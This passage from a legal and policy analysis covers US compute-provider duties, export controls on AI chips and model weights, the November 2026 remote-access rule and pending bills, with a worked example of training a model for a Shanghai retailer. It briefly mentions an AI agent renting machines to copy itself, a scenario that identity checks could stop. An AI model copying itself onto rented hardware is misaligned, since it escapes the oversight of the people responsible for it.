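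The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. For the $139 million training run mentioned earlier, the maximum would be $278 million.

### Duties in force or pending in late 2026

The Commerce Department appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's archive still listed it as proposed in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left the older order on customer identification in place.

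| Text | What it asks of compute providers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Check customers, keep records, be able to shut down a run | Vetoed |
| Commerce proposal of January 2024 | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Apparently never finalised |
| Export rule on remote access | Check customers' links to China and other listed countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |
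| Remote Access Security Act | Nothing directly; it would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access | Passed the House; no Senate passage by mid-November |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Bill introduced in June 2026 |

Of the rules now in force, the export rule comes closest to a duty to check customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November and the comment deadline as 19 January 2027. According to the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. The exporter is also expected to keep records of the foreign data centre's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced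 Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

This puts pressure on compute providers through the companies that sell them chips. An earlier rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), did the same for certain chip sales to China by requiring the recipient to screen remote users. Nvidia has gone further on its own. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the company will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies.

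These checks depend on where a customer comes from, not on whether its model is dangerous. A US data centre that rents machines to an American lab has no comparable federal duty to identify the lab or report its training run.

Two relevant bills are before Congress, and both lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass first. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) noted in July that the bill might still become law as part of the annual defence act. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Under a narrow definition, a company could avoid a rule on machine rental by selling the same computing power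 as a managed service.

The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June, is more modest. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

### The case for using providers as intermediaries

Banks must verify who their clients are and report suspicious ones, a practice called know your customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the same duties for companies that rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would check these customers, keep records and report those matching a high-risk profile set by the government. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which officials would revise as training became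 more efficient.

Egan and Heim were partly looking for a better option than banning Chinese customers. An exporter can't recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country, but a cloud company can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. They also thought a ban would take business from American companies and push China to build its own capacity. They add in a footnote that identity checks could stop an AI agent from renting machines to copy itself onto.

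Executive Order 14110 called for checks and reports only on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues proposed extending these to domestic customers that use enough computing power to train a frontier model. They also proposed four functions for compute providers. Providers would be *securers* who protect weights and data from theft, and *record keepers* who log who used how much computing power. They would also be *verifiers* who check customers' identities and whether a training run matches what the developer told the government, and *enforcers* who refuse or withdraw computing power from customers who break the rules. Airlines already do comparable work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

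The proposal depends on what a provider can learn without reading its customer's data. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical data on hardware use are probably enough to tell large-scale training from running a finished model, and to estimate the number of operations involved. A provider can easily notice a customer renting thousands of the fastest chips on one high-speed network.

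From the bill alone, the provider can only roughly estimate how many operations a training run used. The frontier run in the earlier example uses about 69 million chip-hours. Chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations in that time. At 40% of peak speed they would reach 10^26, and at 15% only about 3.7 × 10^25. The provider needs measurements from the hardware to know which is closer.

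Heim and colleagues concede that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't currently verify what kind of data went into a run or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test. They hope that confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to prove facts about a program without revealing its contents, will eventually allow such checks. For now, a provider could tell a regulator that a customer probably trained a very large model, but not that the model was safe.

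### Privacy, relocation and divided runs

The 2024 proposal called for information on training practices, and Fist wondered whether a French lab would want its American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to track what it was building. Even the dates and size of a run could reveal to a competitor when the lab's next model was coming. Requiring only the customer's identity and the total number of operations would avoid much of this problem, but the government would learn less.

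A related problem is that compute providers may not be independent of the developers they check. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. They would also apply the duties to internal computing, so that a lab couldn't avoid them by owning its data centre. But a company checking its own training run provides little more assurance than the self-reporting that the scheme was meant to improve on.

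Customers can also move their training to countries with weaker oversight, so Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it. The US government's November export rule may be a partial answer, because it attached conditions to American chips in foreign data centres. But a foreign government that tolerates checks aimed at Chinese companies might object to American inspection of its own labs.

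The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to divide the run among providers. A customer that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations could buy 3 × 10^25 from each of four providers, and no provider would see a run above the threshold. The customer could train at one provider, save a checkpoint, copy it to the next and continue, without connecting the data centres. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government, and recommend official guidance on how competitors can share information without breaking antitrust law.

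It might be better for each provider to report large customers to one public office at a lower threshold, such as 10^25 operations, and for that office to add up the totals. The providers would not have to share anything with their competitors. But the totals would be correct only if the office knew that the four accounts belonged to the same customer. Fist warned that anyone able to pay for a frontier training run can also afford false documents and shell companies, so the count of operations would be only as reliable as the identity checks behind it.

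## Training a model for a foreign customer under US export controls

The federal checks on compute providers are part of export law, so they depend on where a customer comes from. A US company that trains a model for a foreign client also has to consider export law. Export rules concern what crosses a border, where the client is headquartered and how the client will use the model, whereas the state acts and the EU AI Act mainly concern who makes a model available and to whom.

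### Export, transfer, release and support

According to Freshfields, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, meaning commodities, software or technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

A company exports an item by sending it out of the United States, and re-exports it by sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within a single foreign country. If a data centre operator in Norway buys US chips for weather forecasting and later sells them to a weapons laboratory in Oslo, it has made an in-country transfer. It may also have made one if it keeps the chips but starts using them to run the laboratory's calculations.

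In these regulations, "release" means revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, for example by letting them inspect it or explaining it to them. The term does not refer to supplying a model to users. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a release to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The release needs a licence if sending the same material to that country would need one. A contractor in Texas could therefore be exporting controlled technology to China by explaining it to a Chinese client's visiting engineer.

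US export controls cover services most directly by restricting "support" from US persons. A US person supports a prohibited end use by helping with it, which can include performing a contract. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Support can be illegal even if no controlled item crosses a border, but only for certain end uses, such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

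### Why renting out a chip was not an export

Sending finished weights to a client abroad resembles any other export of technology. Renting out a chip is different because the chip stays where it is while the customer sends in data and gets back results. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

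The bureau developed this position in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins summarise. In 2009, it advised that if a customer creates technology on rented machines and sends it abroad, the customer, not the compute provider, is the exporter. In 2011, it added that the provider doesn't need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see the customer's controlled data. In 2014, it concluded that letting people use software in the cloud doesn't export the software unless they download it.

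The 2009 opinion protects the compute provider in Case 1 but not the contractor in Case 3. The contractor creates the weights and sends them to the client, so it is the exporter if the weights leave the United States. The 2014 opinion is more useful to a contractor that keeps the weights and gives a foreign client only an interface, since the client uses the model without downloading it. But the bureau was answering questions about particular facts, so a contractor would have to extend its answers by analogy.

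A 2016 amendment also lets companies store technology on foreign servers without it counting as an export, if they encrypt it from end to end and meet several other conditions. They cannot intentionally store it in any of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China, Russia and Iran. The amendment is more useful for storing a backup copy of a model than for training one, because the machines generally have to decrypt the weights before they can change them.

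### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control category for model weights called 4E091. It covered unpublished weights from training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and companies needed a licence to send them to any country. The bureau mainly worried that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. The rule did not restrict using models through an interface.

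The rule did not cover published weights. Perkins Coie notes that the rule also excluded closed models trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model.

An exception applied to companies headquartered in the United States and 18 other countries, including Germany and Japan. A contractor could deliver a covered model to a German client without applying for a licence if the client stored the model securely outside the embargoed countries. The contractor generally had to apply for a licence to deliver one to a Brazilian client.

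The rule also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulatory text, if a company abroad trained a covered model on advanced chips subject to US export rules, the weights were subject to those rules too. The same was true of fine-tuned versions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not classify training as an export, but it restricted training services indirectly. Companies that received chips under the exception had to certify that they would not rent them out to train covered models for companies from outside the listed countries. Data centres with a special approved status could not provide such training either, even for part of a run, but they could fine-tune a covered model using up to 25% as many operations as its original training.

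The bureau also added a red flag for compute providers. Red flags are warning signs that a company must resolve before it goes ahead with a deal. This one applied to a provider that helped train a covered model for a client from outside the listed countries. The bureau saw a "substantial risk" that the weights would later be exported to a country for which a licence was required. If they were exported without one, the provider would have "aided and abetted" a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the client intended to export the model, and then apply for any necessary licence or tell the client to do so.

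The warning was consistent with the 2009 opinion, since the customer was still the exporter of what it made on rented machines, but the provider could now share responsibility. The warning also covered "other computing products or services" that assist in training, which seems broad enough to include contract training.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. An announcement can't repeal a regulation, so the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described it in August 2026 as still in effect but unenforced.

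The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed category 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. In theory, a company that exported covered weights without a licence between May 2025 and November 2026 broke a rule that still existed. But the bureau says it never enforced the rule, so prosecution seems very unlikely.

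### The policy statement of 13 May 2025

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the bureau explained how older export controls could apply to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign compute provider, that will use them to train models for clients headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
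- changing the end use or end user of chips that a compute provider already has, so that they will train models for such clients
- providing support, or performing any contract, service or employment, as a US person, that will or may assist such training

The item on US persons describes contract training almost exactly. It applies regardless of where the servers are or who receives the weights, so a US contractor can't avoid it by training in a third country or keeping the only copy of the model.

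But for all three activities, a licence requirement may arise only when the company has "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and knowing the client's nationality is not enough. A model that helps a Chinese retailer answer customers' questions does not meet this condition just because it is large.

The bureau weakened this limit somewhat by saying that access to advanced chips for training has "the potential to enable" such uses in D:5 countries. The better reading is that this phrase explains why the bureau issued the statement. A cautious lawyer might instead conclude that any big training run for a Chinese client is suspect, but if a general potential were enough, the requirement to know how the particular model will be used would have no effect.

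Under the export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and the bureau warns companies not to "self-blind". For example, a client might describe itself as a logistics company but supply satellite images of missile bases as training data. A contractor that decides not to ask why could still have the required knowledge. The bureau can also restrict a foreign company's access to US items by adding it to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the company has not violated the regulations.

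### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The statement left a large gap because a Chinese company with no known military links appeared to be free to rent the most advanced US chips in another country, even though it still couldn't buy them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

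The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a significant amount of computing power "to or for" companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. The rule applies whatever the client's purpose, except for systems that only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content.

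The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 15,832. National Law Review calculates that 758 of these chips exceed the threshold.

That is a small cluster for frontier training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier examples, a data centre just below the threshold could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, and 758 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. Training a frontier model for a Chinese client in a few months therefore takes far more computing power than the rule allows without a licence.

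Splitting the work among several data centres would help only if they weren't linked. The bureau adds together centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and Morrison Foerster point out that the links can be digital. A single training run spread across ten centres would almost certainly link them. It is less clear whether centres that only pass a checkpoint from one to the next count as linked.

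The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. If the data centre starts using them for a Chinese client above the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change as an in-country transfer and requires the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer to obtain a licence. Data centres that were already serving such clients have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

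The bureau has also reinterpreted a 2023 control on exporting chips "for" companies headquartered in these countries. It now says the control already applied if such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke this control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". That seems fair, since companies had relied for years on the bureau's advice that renting out computing power was not an export.

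### A model trained for a client in Shanghai

Suppose a US company agrees to train a model for a retailer headquartered in Shanghai. The US company rents 30,000 H100 chips in a Norwegian data centre for a little over three months. The retailer wants an assistant that writes answers to shoppers' questions, so the exception for recommendation systems doesn't apply. Nothing suggests a military use.

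Before November 2026, the training probably needed no licence. The chips were already in Norway, the contractor was an ordinary American customer, and the policy statement did not apply without knowledge of a weapons or intelligence use. If the job took more than half of the data centre's computing power, the bureau might now argue that the retailer was the centre's main user. That would require treating the retailer as the user even though the contractor operated the machines.

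Under the November rule, the training very likely needs a licence. The 30,000 chips have a combined score of about 475 million, nearly 40 times the threshold. Although the retailer never logs in, the contractor is using the computing power "for" it. WilmerHale also say the rule can apply when a permitted customer trains or provides models for a company in a D:5 country, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives a similar reading. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to check whether an intermediary is providing "model-training services for a restricted entity".

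The data centre's operator may not know about the retailer, because its direct customer is the American contractor. The contractor could be the "other party" responsible for the transfer, so before the run starts it should tell the operator about the retailer and settle who will apply for the licence. Owning the servers would not help the contractor, because the rule has no exception for foreign data centres that US companies operate.

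After training, the contractor at first keeps the weights in Norway and lets the retailer use the model through an interface. The weights don't leave the data centre, so the contractor has not exported or re-exported them. The training still required a licence, because the contractor carried it out for the retailer, regardless of where the weights ended up.

Running the model also uses computing power for the retailer. If one copy of the trillion-weight model needs about 30 chips, the contractor could run 25 copies on 750 chips and stay just below the threshold. It would exceed the threshold with a twenty-sixth copy, or with fewer copies if the same data centre also served other Chinese companies.

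The retailer then asks for the weights, and the contractor sends them to Shanghai. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for this, because the contractor trained a covered model on controlled chips, but that provision no longer exists. Whether the regulations apply to the weights at all now depends mainly on whether the weights count as American technology. The contractor could argue that they were created in Norway. The bureau could reply that American engineers produced them with code sent from the United States. The contractor's argument would be much weaker if it had copied the weights to California for testing, because the regulations cover items in the United States, and sending the weights out again would be an export.

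Even if the weights are subject to the regulations, no control category now lists them. Exporters generally need no licence to send technology without its own category to China, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The contractor may therefore need a licence to train the model but not to deliver it. Previously, renting out the machines was uncontrolled, but sending the trained model abroad could require a licence.

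The gap is wider if the contractor trains the model in the United States. National Law Review notes that the November rule covers only foreign data centres, because chips in American ones have not left the country. The contractor could train the same model in Texas and send the weights to Shanghai, subject mainly to restrictions on prohibited uses and users. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer identification would have made some of these training runs reportable. A contractor still shouldn't treat the absence of a control category as permission to export. In June 2026, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models while it was not enforcing any general rule on weights.

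For a client in France or Brazil with no parent company in a D:5 country, neither the training nor the delivery would normally need a licence. This changes if the client is ordering the model for a Chinese company, because the contractor is then indirectly training it for that company.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives has passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that would settle part of the uncertainty about renting out chips. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a US-controlled item through a network, from a different location than the item. The access may be deliberate, reckless or negligent. The Commerce Department must also find that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

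The bill would let the bureau choose which items, countries and customers its licensing rules cover. The Senate version, which Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is more specific. According to Latham & Watkins, its targets include access used to train models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights.

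The House definition could extend beyond chips. Model weights on an American server are also an item, and a foreign customer who queries the model arguably has remote access to them. The bureau could then try to require licenses for foreign use of hosted models, which the Diffusion Rule deliberately did not restrict. That would affect a contractor that keeps the weights and lets its foreign client use the model through an interface.

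The bill's definition may not cover the training in the Shanghai example, because it requires access by a foreign person, and in that example an American contractor logs in and runs the machines. A regulator could argue that the client has access through the contractor, but the bill lacks the November rule's broad phrase "to or for".

| Text | Effect on training services | Effect on finished weights | Status in December 2026 |
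|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Indirect limits on training covered models for clients outside 19 listed countries | Licence for unpublished weights from 10^26 operations | Never enforced; removed 19 November 2026 |
| May 2025 policy statement | Licence may be necessary if the model serves weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Not addressed | Guidance on existing controls |
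| November 2026 rule | Licence for foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to or for D:5 companies | Removes category 4E091 | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act, House version | Would let the bureau regulate foreign persons' remote access | Might cover access to hosted models | Passed the House but not the Senate |

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that senators are also considering proposals on licence reviews, chip tracking and aligning allies' restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department floated a tiered licensing system for chip exports in March 2026 but withdrew it just over a week later.

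### Whether to control the service itself

The main argument for controlling remote access is that a company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns, so an export ban that covers only purchases won't stop a company that can pay the rent. *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes cloud access as a loophole that lets "foreign bad actors" use advanced chips. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia-equipped servers in Thailand. If he is right, rented chips have already supported a leading Chinese model.

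Another reason to control the service is that a licensing officer can then stop a training run before any weights exist. A control on weights works only if someone checks the file before export.

The strongest objection to the November rule is that the bureau may not have the authority for all of it. The 2018 act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and a chip that stays in the same rack with the same owner does not clearly fall under any of these. WilmerHale point out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. Senator McCormick's argument for his bill also supports the objection, since he said that the bureau "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models by remote access.

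The bureau's best answer is that it is regulating the use of chips, not the sale of a service. Export law has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods, and a chip that starts training models for a Chinese company has a new end use even if it doesn't move. This argument is reasonable when a data centre received its chips on the condition that it wouldn't use them this way, but weaker when it bought them while the bureau was still advising that renting out computing power was not an export.

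Controls on remote access also cause practical problems. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing cloud access while a licence application is pending, which could stop a training run partway through. Chip sellers have to spend time and money checking their customers' customers. Foreign governments may object, since the bureau has said it may respond with import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion.

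Some of these objections are weaker for contract training than for machine rental. A contractor knows who ordered the model, sees much of the training data and decides how to build it, so it can judge the model's purpose far better than a chip seller two steps away. It supplies expertise as well as computing power, which makes its help more valuable to a client that couldn't train a frontier model alone. A control on the contractor would apply equally to training in Texas and in Norway, and would close the gap that the November rule leaves for American data centres.

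The 2018 act already lets the government control some activities of US persons, whether or not an item moves, but only those connected with specified uses and users, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services. This probably explains why the bureau's policy statement is limited to those. Congress would probably have to extend that power before the bureau could require a licence for training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese client, wherever the contractor does the work. The Remote Access Security Act would not clearly do so, because it regulates foreign customers' access to American technology rather than the work Americans do for them.
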